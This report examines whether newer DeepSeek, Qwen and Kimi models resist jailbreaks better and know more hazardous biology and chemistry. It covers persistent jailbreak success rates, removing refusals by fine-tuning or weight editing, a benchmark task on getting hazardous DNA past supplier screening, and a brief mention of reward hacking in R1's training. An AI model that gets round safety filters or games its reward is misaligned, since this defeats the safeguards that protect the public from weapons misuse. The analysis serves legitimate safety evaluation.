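V4 Pro may be harder to jailbreak than V3 even though they have the same score. If V3 failed on the first attempt at each task and V4 Pro on the tenth, the attacks would have a 100% success rate against both. Even a model that resists 80% of attempts, each independent of the others, has only about a 2% chance (0.8^18) of resisting all 18 attempts on a task, so it would fail on about 98 of the 100 tasks. The average number of attempts needed to jailbreak each model would show any difference, but the laboratory reported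 only the final success rates.

V4 Pro offered no more protection than V3 when measured by the final rate, which is the one that matters for a persistent attacker. This result covers only what the models wrote. The study's abstract describes laboratory validation, but the team stopped before making any of the hazardous proteins. GPT-4o, rather than specialists checking the science, judged whether the responses were dangerous or safe.

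These results are compatible with FORTRESS, on which Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro score far better than R1. FORTRESS uses prompts written in advance, while the Shanghai attacker changed its approach after each refusal. A model can learn to resist familiar kinds of jailbreak and still fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting. Neither Qwen3.8 Max nor K3.1 Pro was in the Shanghai study or FAR.AI's May test, so how they would do against such an attacker is unknown.

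### Removing refusals from the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can change them so that the model stops refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) measured how much more dangerous this makes a model. It tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Meta's Llama 3 models.

They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two rates:

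Effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after someone removes a model's refusals. The knowledge questions come from WMDP, and the dangerous requests come from a new set of 283 questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. To keep refusals from lowering the knowledge score, the team checked which answer option the model rated most likely, even if it would have declined to reply.

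In the imagined example at the start of this report, effective dangerous capability was 40% for the old version and 24% for the new one. Removing all the refusals would raise it to 50% and 80%, so the safety gap is 10 points for the old version and 56 for the new one. The gap measures how much of a model's apparent safety depends on nobody changing the weights. It is a poor measure of how well the developer did the safety training, because good training on a model with a lot of knowledge can produce a large gap.

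Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened as models got larger. They removed refusals either by further training on as few as 51 examples or by editing the weights without training. Editing the weights did less damage to the model's ordinary answers. Because the study includes only one Qwen generation, it can't show whether Alibaba's later models are easier or harder to alter. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate when it answers a dangerous request in full as it is on multiple-choice questions, which nobody can safely check in public.

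*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published by Yong and colleagues in April 2026, compared K2.5's refusals with those of two closed American models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, K2.5 refused fewer CBRNE requests than either model. After $500 worth of further training, its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 100% to 5%.

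Nexairi Mentis is a secondary source and gives no rates for the CBRNE comparison, but the direction fits BioTIER, where K2.5 refused 13.8% of the dangerous biology prompts. K2.5 had a perfect score on HarmBench, which is another sign that a model can refuse everything on a well-known public test and still answer most specialist questions. HarmBench has only one category for chemical and biological harm, so the drop to 5% mostly concerns other subjects. Refusals about weapons are unlikely to have survived when nearly all the others disappeared, but the overall figure can't rule that out.

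FAR.AI showed in 2025 that further training could make a distilled R1 model comply with harmful requests. None of these studies retrained an older and a newer version of the same model in the same way, so there is no evidence on whether refusals in DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi weights have become harder to remove.

### Do more refusals still help?

One argument that refusals help little is that they are often the only safeguard in a downloaded model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models mostly lack the protections that a hosting service adds. Once one person has removed the refusals, others can use the altered copy without knowing how to remove them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which looked at terrorist misuse of AI models, found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models altered in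 this way.

Older versions also stay available. If V4 Pro refuses a question, the user can ask a downloaded copy of V3.1, which refused almost nothing in BioTIER. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly notes that people refused by one model could look for another that will help. On this view, the danger depends on the most capable model that will answer, and a safer new release reduces it only if the older and altered models are much less useful.

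Refusals have real benefits even if every determined attacker gets past them. Most people never alter a model or even download one. The largest Chinese models need expensive hardware. CAISI, for example, ran V4 Pro on rented data-center processors. A casual user is far more likely to use DeepSeek's app or a website that hosts the model, and some of these users will give up if the model refuses. Refusals also keep a model from giving dangerous details to someone who didn't set out to get them.

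How large they are depends on how often the model refuses and on whether the people who most need its help to build a weapon are also the people a refusal would stop. V4 Pro still answered about four fifths of BioTIER's dangerous prompts when asked directly, so even a casual user usually got an answer on technical biology. A beginner needs more help than a trained virologist and is more likely to be put off by a refusal, while the virologist may be able to alter a model or get help from someone who can.

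This makes the public jailbreak for V3.2 the most worrying of FAR.AI's results. It took about 15 minutes and required no special hardware or access to the weights, so it would hardly slow anyone willing to spend months trying to make a weapon. The added refusals in newer releases probably stop some curious or impulsive users, but a beginner with a serious plan could find a way around them just by searching social media.

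## Have hazardous-knowledge scores risen with each release?

Once a user gets past a model's refusals, the help they receive depends on what the model knows. The best evidence on whether newer versions know more comes from Reflection AI, which tested Kimi K2.6 and K3 together in November 2026. K3 scored at least seven percentage points higher on molecular biology, but the two tied on virology. Most other comparisons cover only one version from each company, so they can't show whether scores rose between releases.

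### How the main tests work

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a public multiple-choice test with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The test covers knowledge that someone would need before or alongside the dangerous steps, and leaves out anything too sensitive to publish.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, is much harder. Its questions are about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and many depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

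The experts' low score is partly due to the marking. A VCT question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Suppose a question lists five possible reasons why a yeast culture won't grow, and A, C and E are correct. A model that selects A and C gets no credit because it missed E, and one that selects A, B, C and E gets none because B is wrong. Both score the same as a model that misjudges all five statements by selecting only B and D. A random guess at this question has about a 3% chance of being right, since there are 31 ways to select at least one of five statements.

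This marking also magnifies differences in skill. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole question right 33% of the time (0.8^5). At 90% per statement, that rises to 59%. By the same calculation, a VCT score of 52% means judging about 88% of statements correctly, and an expert score of 21% means about 73%. The models' lead is therefore smaller per statement than in the raw scores.

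SecureBio has three related tests without images:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods.
- World-Class Biology has 96 questions on advanced research that need written answers. Graders check each answer for required points and for specific errors.

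The first two use the same all-or-nothing marking as VCT.

Scores from different editions of a test shouldn't be treated as one series. VCT had 322 questions when SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the July edition has 279. The text-only part grew from 101 questions in an earlier version to 107 in July.

### Why WMDP no longer separates recent models

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a new Meta model with three other open-weight models, including Qwen3-Coder, a version of Qwen3 made for programming. The table shows the results for those three.

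| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | VCT, 101 text-only questions | Pathogen test | Molecular biology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 86.3% | 73.3% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Human experts | – | – | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% |

GPT-oss-120B and Llama 4 Maverick score almost the same on WMDP's biology questions but differ by 13 points on VCT, more than chance would explain, so WMDP doesn't capture a real difference in ability. Qwen3-Coder is only three points behind them on WMDP biology, but it barely beats the experts on VCT and the pathogen test.

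WMDP biology scores also differ little between older and newer models. In August 2026, Agarwal gave the questions to GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, and to two much newer Chinese models. GPT-4o scored 85.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 86.7% and Kimi K3 88.9%. K3's lead over GPT-4o is probably real, but it is less than four points after more than two years. K3's lead over V4 Pro could be due to chance.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already described WMDP as largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to rank them. They thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz and considered VCT far more informative about weapons. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found a similar problem across biology tests.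 Many tasks now reveal little about new models, and recent gains have come mostly on the difficult ones.

Because WMDP is public, developers can also train on its questions, as OpenAI did when it made an experimental version of GPT-oss as capable as possible in biology.

### OpenAI's comparison in 2025

That experiment comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing GPT-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it. The team trained a copy to stop refusing, gave it more training in biology, and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared this copy with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on four biology tests.

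On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge about making biological weapons, the modified GPT-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 and one point higher than o3. So in the summer of 2025, K2, which has no reasoning mode, already scored close to o3, one of OpenAI's best models.

In a second test, the models gave long answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The modified GPT-oss scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%, and its lead over the three Chinese models was within the margin of error.

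The other two tests involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On the public one, ProtocolQA, the modified GPT-oss scored slightly higher than R1-0528, but both scored below the experts' 54%. The second test used procedures that specialists had written from their own laboratory work and that were not available online. Both the modified and the ordinary GPT-oss clearly outscored all three Chinese models on it. These models may have been better at recalling published knowledge than at practical troubleshooting.

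The comparison favored GPT-oss because the Chinese models had no extra training and, in most tests, no browser. When Wallace and colleagues compared them with the ordinary GPT-oss without a browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

These results can't show a trend because they include only one version from each company. SecureBio's own four tests, which it ran with OpenAI for the same study, covered only R1-0528 because K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late. On average, R1-0528 scored about three to five points below the modified GPT-oss.

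DeepSeek reported that R1-0528 scored nearly ten points higher than R1 on a test of hard science questions. This is the main evidence on whether hazardous knowledge increased between the two releases, but the test covers physics, chemistry and biology and was not designed to measure hazardous knowledge. The gain shows that R1-0528 was better at science, probably including some science useful for weapons, but not how much better it was in that area.

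### The November 2026 results

The *Beam Model Technical Report* has the best comparison of recent versions. Reflection AI used the same settings for all 13 models in its BioTIER run and asked each model every biology question three times. In the table, scores marked "below" or "or lower" are upper limits inferred from the model's place in the ranking.

| Model | VCT, 107 text-only questions | Pathogen test | Molecular biology test | World-Class Biology | WMDP chemistry |
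|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% | Below 60% | 52.3% or lower | 43.4% or lower | 77.0% or lower |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Below 52% | Below 60% | 47.7% | 43.4% or lower | 77.0% or lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Below 52% | 60.0% | 52.3% or lower | 43.4% or lower | 77.0% or lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | Below 60% | 52.3% or lower | 38.2% | 77.0% or lower |
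| Qwen3.8 Max | Below 52% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 43.4% | 77.0% or lower |
| Expert reference | 21.1% | 31% | 33% | 14% | – |

All six models beat the expert reference on VCT, the pathogen test and the molecular biology test. The lowest score among the 13 models on the pathogen test was 48.3%.

Kimi K3 scored at least as high as K2.6 on all five tests. Its clearest gain was in molecular biology, where it scored at least 7.0 points higher. It also gained at least 4.5 points on World-Class Biology. On VCT, each model answered correctly in 162 of 321 attempts.

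None of these differences is conclusive. The margin of error, calculated the same way as for the BioTIER pairs, is about 10 points for the molecular biology test and 14 for World-Class Biology. The real margins are narrower, but calculating them requires the results for each question. The VCT tie is just as uncertain, and K3 could be a few points better or worse at this kind of virology. K3's knowledge probably grew in the three months between the releases, though not equally in every subject.

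DeepSeek's closest pair of models is V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. The newer model scored higher on the pathogen test, by between a fraction of a point and 11.7 points. Its molecular biology score was at most 4.6 points higher and may have been lower. V4.1 Flash, the newest DeepSeek model, also scored higher than the larger V4 Pro on the pathogen test but lower on VCT.

These results can't be connected to R1's because Wallace and colleagues used earlier editions of SecureBio's tests and compared R1-0528 with a specially trained GPT-oss that Reflection AI did not test. DeepSeek's models have improved so much at science in general that their knowledge of virology and pathogens has very likely increased since early 2025, but these tests don't measure the increase.

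Qwen3.8 Max was the only Qwen model in the November test, so the closest evidence of a Qwen trend comes from comparing molecular biology scores across two reports. Qwen3-Coder scored 38.5% in Meta's report, and Qwen3.8 Max scored 59.0% in Reflection AI's. Both reports describe a 200-question test with an expert reference score of 33%, so they may have used the same edition. GPT-oss-120B, which took both tests, scored 47.4% in Meta's and between 43.2% and 52.3% in Reflection AI's, so changing the tester shifted its score by no more than about five points.

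A 20-point gap is too large to come from chance or from a difference of that size between testers. However, Qwen3-Coder is a programming model without a reasoning mode, while Qwen3.8 Max is a general model that reasoned before answering. Some of the gap could come from those differences rather than from a year of new releases. Testing the original Qwen3 with reasoning on would measure Alibaba's progress much better.

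The chemistry scores need separate treatment because Reflection AI checked which option each model gave the highest probability on the WMDP questions, as FAR.AI did in its study of Qwen2.5. The models didn't write answers, so refusals couldn't affect the scores, but the models also couldn't reason. K3 had the third-highest score, 77.0%, behind two models from Z.ai, and K2.6 scored no higher than K3. It is unclear how much Kimi's chemistry knowledge grew between K2.6 and K3, if at all.

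American closed models are not far ahead in biology. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested before release scored 56.2% on molecular biology and 53.2% on World-Class Biology. K3 scored 59.3% and 47.9%, respectively, in November. The testers and possibly the question sets differed, so these figures show only that the two models are in a similar range. In its discussion of BioTIER, SecureBio estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability.

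SecureBio's public dashboard is a better source for long series of scores, because SecureBio runs the tests with identical settings. The dashboard covers more than three years and nine developers, and combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index. In its announcement, SecureBio reports that leading models have outscored the human experts and are still improving. This finding is about the whole field, so it doesn't show whether any one Chinese company's scores rose with each release.

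OpenAI and Reflection AI both tested these models to show that their own open-weight releases would add little danger, which gave them a reason to present existing Chinese models as capable. The risk of bias is smaller for the multiple-choice tests, which have fixed answers, than for World-Class Biology, which Reflection AI scored with the same three graders it used for BioTIER, including K2.6.

### Do refusals hide some of the knowledge?

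Refusals can drastically lower a knowledge score. In Agarwal's test, filtering blocked 757 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model got 65.1% of the others right, but its overall score was 26.4%, about the same as guessing. Moonshot's own service left so many of the same questions unanswered that Kimi K3 could have scored at most 6.9% there, compared with 88.9% without the filter.

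Refusals also lower some closed American models' scores on SecureBio's tests. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio therefore also calculates accuracy on only the questions a model answered. This correction helps, but the corrected score will be too high if a model refuses mainly the hardest questions.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on the index than older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. A falling score therefore does not prove that a developer removed dangerous knowledge.

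Refusals probably had little effect on the Chinese models' scores in the November test. Reflection AI counted refusals separately only on World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, so at most one Chinese model refused more often. If K3 also refused 4.9% of the time, its score on the questions it answered would be about 50.4% instead of 47.9%.

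Refusals also don't explain K3's gain over K2.6 in molecular biology. That test consists of routine laboratory questions, and both models answered at least 97.7% of the harmless biology questions in the same report. Even if K2.6 had refused 2.3% of the test and K3 none, the difference would account for only about a third of the smallest possible gain.

Some models refused to answer in OpenAI's long-form test on biological threats, so Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. The Chinese models' scores on that test therefore measure what a persistent user could get rather than what someone who asked once would get.

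### A trial with novices

Reflection AI also tested whether people could use this knowledge. It recruited 20 participants with no STEM background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting, and ten used a pre-release version of Beam. They weren't told which model they had.

Each participant had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using only the model for help. Scientists have already reconstructed this virus and published papers on the work. An expert marked each plan on 14 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by importance. These made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages without failing.

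| Group | Mean score | Median score | Participants with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Beam | 0.4 | 0 | 9 of 10 |

One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the K3 group's total. Without that user, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

The trial is far too small to show that K3 was more helpful than Beam. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the model made no difference, at least two of those three would still have ended up in the K3 group half the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the result is not statistically significant.

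Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, meaning a real improvement over what they could do without it. The zeros support this for most participants, but the trial had no group working without an AI model, so it didn't measure uplift directly. Some of the zeros could also have come from refusals rather than gaps in the models' knowledge.

The participant who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average suggests, because one capable person could be enough to cause harm. One of the ten participants scored this high, so the true share of similar novices who could do as well with K3 could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. Nobody tried the plan in a laboratory, so it is also unclear whether it would have worked.

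The trial did not include K2.6 or any other Chinese model, so it does not show how much, if at all, K3's higher knowledge scores would matter to a novice.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on biology tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not help an amateur, because the tests leave out much of the work.

One missing part is physical skill. A model can explain how a cell culture should look, but a person still has to keep the cells alive. Much of this skill comes from practice, and multiple-choice questions can't test it. Another missing part is access to equipment and materials. Virologists describe the laboratories needed to make synthetic viruses as expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. SecureBio contrasts this with cyberattacks, where a model can find a weakness, write the code and run it entirely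 on a computer.

These objections have limits. Many people already have access to a laboratory, and some of the knowledge that skeptics call tacit can be put into words. VCT was designed to test such knowledge, and the newer Chinese models score more than twice as high as the experts on its text-only questions. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but that no one could rule it out.

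Tests in which a model uses software are a little closer to real work. One task in SecureBio's ABC-Bench has the model design pieces of DNA that someone could order and join. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt, but 11 of the 13 models in the November test solved all ten examples at least once, so this task will soon be too easy to show further progress. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, on a harder task that involves getting hazardous DNA past the checks suppliers run on orders. Reflection AI graded these designs by computer and did not order any DNA, so neither result shows that the designs would work.

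Scores on a released model can also understate what it could do after someone modifies it. When OpenAI modified GPT-oss, most of the improvement in biology results came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and the modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Nobody has reported modifying and testing successive DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi models in this way.

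Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. If such a trial gave one group K2.6 and another K3, it could show whether K3, which scores higher on written tests, also helps people do better in the laboratory.

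## What safety training do the developers describe?

DeepSeek's most detailed account of its safety training and testing is in a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of test questions that included a jailbreak. A filter on DeepSeek's service cut this to 4.3%, but people who download R1 don't get the filter. The tests had no category for biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's 2026 report on V4 has no section on safety.

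Alibaba has published a separate filter that anyone can download. Moonshot's K2 report includes safety tests that cover biological and chemical weapons, but only as part of a wider group of crimes.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harm

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released with the R1 model in January 2025, has one passage on safety training. After training R1 to reason, DeepSeek ran another stage of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. In this stage, DeepSeek checked both R1's reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. The passage doesn't mention specific subjects, such as biology or chemistry, and the paper's benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and writing, but not safety.

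R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0% for V3. The paper attributes the gap mainly to safety training, which made R1 refuse some of the questions. DeepSeek put R1's score without this training at over 70%. The training therefore changed R1's behavior on some subjects, even though outside testers found that R1 rarely refused questions about weapons. The paper does not identify the questions that R1 refused.

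Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version, explain how the training worked:

1. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies written by models, each labeled safe or unsafe according to the company's guidelines.
2. It used them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies for safety.
3. R1 then wrote several replies to each prompt, and the training made the replies with above-average scores more likely.

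The size of the push for or against a reply depends on its advantage:

Advantage = (reply's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose R1 writes four replies to a dangerous request. Two are refusals and score 1, and two are full answers and score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each answer has an advantage of −1, which makes R1 more likely to refuse after training. If all four replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the safety scores for that prompt don't change R1's behavior.

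The outcome of the safety training therefore depends heavily on which replies the reward model can classify as unsafe. If its examples included blunt requests for weapons but few technical questions about pathogens, the training would have done little to make R1 refuse the technical ones. That would fit the later results for R1-0528, which refused most blunt biology questions but few expert ones. The paper's main text doesn't break the 106,000 prompts down by subject, so this is only a possible explanation.

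DeepSeek also used rewards for general requests, including the safety reward, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with model-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better replies.

DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's safety training in the September version, but both papers describe the same model, so the added detail isn't evidence that the company did more safety training after January.

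The six smaller distilled models did not go through this stage. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated before R1's final safety training, and did not use reinforcement learning on them. They may have learned to refuse some requests from those examples or from the Qwen and Llama models they started from, but a refusal test of a distilled model is weak evidence of how well R1's own safety training worked.

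### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

The paper's supplementary information contains a safety report on R1. It describes a provider filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, on the company's official service. The filter first compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If the question contains one, the filter sends the question and R1's answer to V3, along with a set of safety standards, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

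One of the 11 standards bars advice on making dangerous items, including weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals". This is the closest the safety report comes to addressing biological and chemical weapons. V3 reviews only conversations that match a keyword, so it would not check the answer given to a specialist who asked about a laboratory step without using a listed word. The supplement prints the whole review prompt but only describes the keyword list, so outsiders can't tell how many biology questions would go unreviewed.

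DeepSeek wrote its own test questions in four categories: discrimination, illegal behavior, harmful behavior and ethics. These contain 28 subcategories, including drugs, violence, cybercrime and threats to national security, but none for biological or chemical weapons. Each subcategory has 20 questions in Chinese, plus English translations, for a total of 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

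GPT-4o sorted the replies into three groups. A safe reply engages with the question and warns about the risks, an unsafe one breaks the safety standards, and a rejection declines to answer.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, direct | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
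| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

The table shows how much of R1's apparent safety depended on the filter. The first row shows what R1's own safety training achieved, which is about the level of safety a person running R1 at home would get. The second row applies only to services that add the filter. DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar one.

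Guo and colleagues call R1's safety without the filter moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for direct questions, where the gap of about three percentage points is within the margin of error, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's own test therefore supports Cisco's early finding that R1 was unusually easy to jailbreak, though GPT-4o's result may include the effect of OpenAI's filters.

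The test also compares R1 with V3, which Cisco's experiment did not do. The two models share a base model but differ in their later training. R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3 to both direct and jailbroken questions, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The cause could be R1's reasoning training or a difference in safety training. Grading may also have contributed, because the supplement doesn't specify whether GPT-4o received R1's reasoning as well as its answers.

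Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on illegal and criminal behavior, the category closest to weapons. That was about 127 of 440 questions and the highest share of any model in the test. V3's share was 17.3%. The filter reduced R1's share to 6.6%, and only with it is DeepSeek's conclusion true that R1 does exceptionally well in this category.

DeepSeek also ran six public safety tests, including HarmBench, on which R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. V3 scored 67.0% without the filter, and the four models from other companies scored between 72.7% and 84.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, but these can't fully explain it. About a quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyright, so even if R1 had failed all of them, it would still have failed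 more than half of the others. The supplement gives no separate score for HarmBench's chemical and biological category.

R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the reasoning and graded only the final answers. So for roughly 23% of the requests, the harmful content was in the reasoning but not in the answer. Anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning, so the 35.0% score better reflects what they could get from the model.

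The supplement also says that DeepSeek treats a low rejection rate as desirable, because a safe reply can inform the user and warn about risks. In a further test across 50 languages, a safe reply earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe reply none. A model that refused everything would have scored 80% on this test, more than R1's 74.2% without the filter. A thoughtful answer is often better than a refusal in most of DeepSeek's categories, such as discrimination or family ethics, but detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous may have no answer that is both useful and safe.

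The filter's strong results may not hold for later releases or for the API. In FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro in May 2026, jailbreaks worked at least 98% of the time on DeepSeek's own API. Either the filter did not cover the API or the newer jailbreaks got past it.

### DeepSeek V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek did not continue to report on safety in the detail it gave for R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published less than three months after the R1 safety report, lists three limitations in its conclusion: narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models, longer outputs for the same quality, and weaker results on complex tasks. The list omits weak resistance to jailbreaks, which DeepSeek had just documented in R1.

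*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the preview versions of V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Its table of contents has no section on safety. Its long, technical accounts of the training data and the later training stages don't mention refusals, weapons or harmful requests.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use. It then trained a single final model to match the outputs of more than ten of these specialists. This distillation step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for V3.2. R1's safety reward had been part of such a mixed stage, and the V4 report doesn't name a safety specialist, so it is unclear from the report where safety training would fit in V4's process.

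DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that give each reply a single score, which it had used for R1's safety training. For tasks with no simple way to check the answer, V4 itself judges replies against written criteria. The report doesn't describe any criteria that check replies for dangerous details, though such criteria could be included.

DeepSeek's report says the company gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports when it collected long documents for training. The only web-page filtering it describes removed automatically generated and templated text. A developer can also try to remove dangerous biology or chemistry from the training data so that the model never learns it, but the report mentions no such step. After this initial training alone, V4 Pro scored 53.9% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge across many subjects, compared with 45.0% for V3.2. The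 test isn't specific to weapons, but the higher score suggests that V4 Pro started out with more knowledge of advanced science than V3.2.

DeepSeek may have done safety training that the V4 report doesn't describe. V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, and it refused about four times as many dangerous biology prompts in BioTIER as V3.1 did. Something in the model or the service must have changed, but the report doesn't explain what.

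The BioTIER result may also depend on V4's reasoning setting. V4 has three such settings, and DeepSeek trained specialist models separately for each. At the highest setting, which BioTIER used, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to be extremely thorough and to test its logic against "adversarial scenarios". RefusalBench showed that a system prompt can change R1's refusal rate considerably, so V4 Pro may refuse more at this setting than at others. If so, users of the lower settings would see less improvement than BioTIER found.

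### Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba's main published safety tool, Qwen3Guard, is separate from its Qwen models. The Qwen team released it in September 2025 as a family of open-weight classifiers that label prompts and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen3Guard has no specific category for biological and chemical weapons. Instructions for making or using weapons fall under violence, and other crimes have a separate category.

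Qwen3Guard is more open than DeepSeek's filter, since anyone can download it, test it and run it alongside any model. But like DeepSeek's filter, it is optional for anyone who downloads the developer's models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, credits Alibaba with a two-layer strategy. The Qwen team is responsible for one layer, the models, and Alibaba's security team is responsible for the other.

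Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on K2 includes safety tests. Moonshot used an automated red-teaming tool to send K2 requests in five groups: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. The crime group includes chemical and biological weapons, the most direct reference to the subject in any of the three companies' reports discussed here. Moonshot sent the requests both directly and with several kinds of attack, including encoded text, repeated automatic rewriting, and conversations that gradually become more dangerous. It ran the same tests on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and on a large Qwen3 model.

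The K2 report combines the results within each group of subjects. The crime group covers weapons, drugs, cybercrime, copyright and other offenses, so a high score for the group could hide a low one for weapons. The tool also produced only a few prompts for each subject. The results are therefore weak evidence about weapons, and they can't serve as a baseline for later Kimi models unless someone repeats the test on those models.

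The relevant published safety evaluations of K2.5 and K3 came from outside Moonshot. Yong and colleagues tested K2.5's refusals, and Agarwal and Reflection AI tested K3's. Outsiders can measure how a model behaves, but they usually can't find out what safety training it had. If K2.6 refuses slightly more than K2.5, for example, only Moonshot can confirm whether it trained the newer model to do so.

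### Do the companies test for dangerous capabilities?

A developer has to find out how much a model could help someone cause harm before deciding how much protection its release needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish such tests for biological weapons.

In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about one model each. It marked biological and chemical risks as "Not Mentioned" for both DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and did the same for cyberattacks, automated AI research and scheming. R1's entry for biological and chemical risks is consistent with the *Nature* paper, whose safety tests measured R1's replies to risky requests and not its ability to help with a weapon.

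Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Some American companies had reported long evaluations with outside specialists, but xAI had given only a short account for Grok 4, with results on WMDP, the text-only part of VCT and other existing tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba have the staff and computing power to run and report such tests, and running WMDP takes little work compared with training a model.

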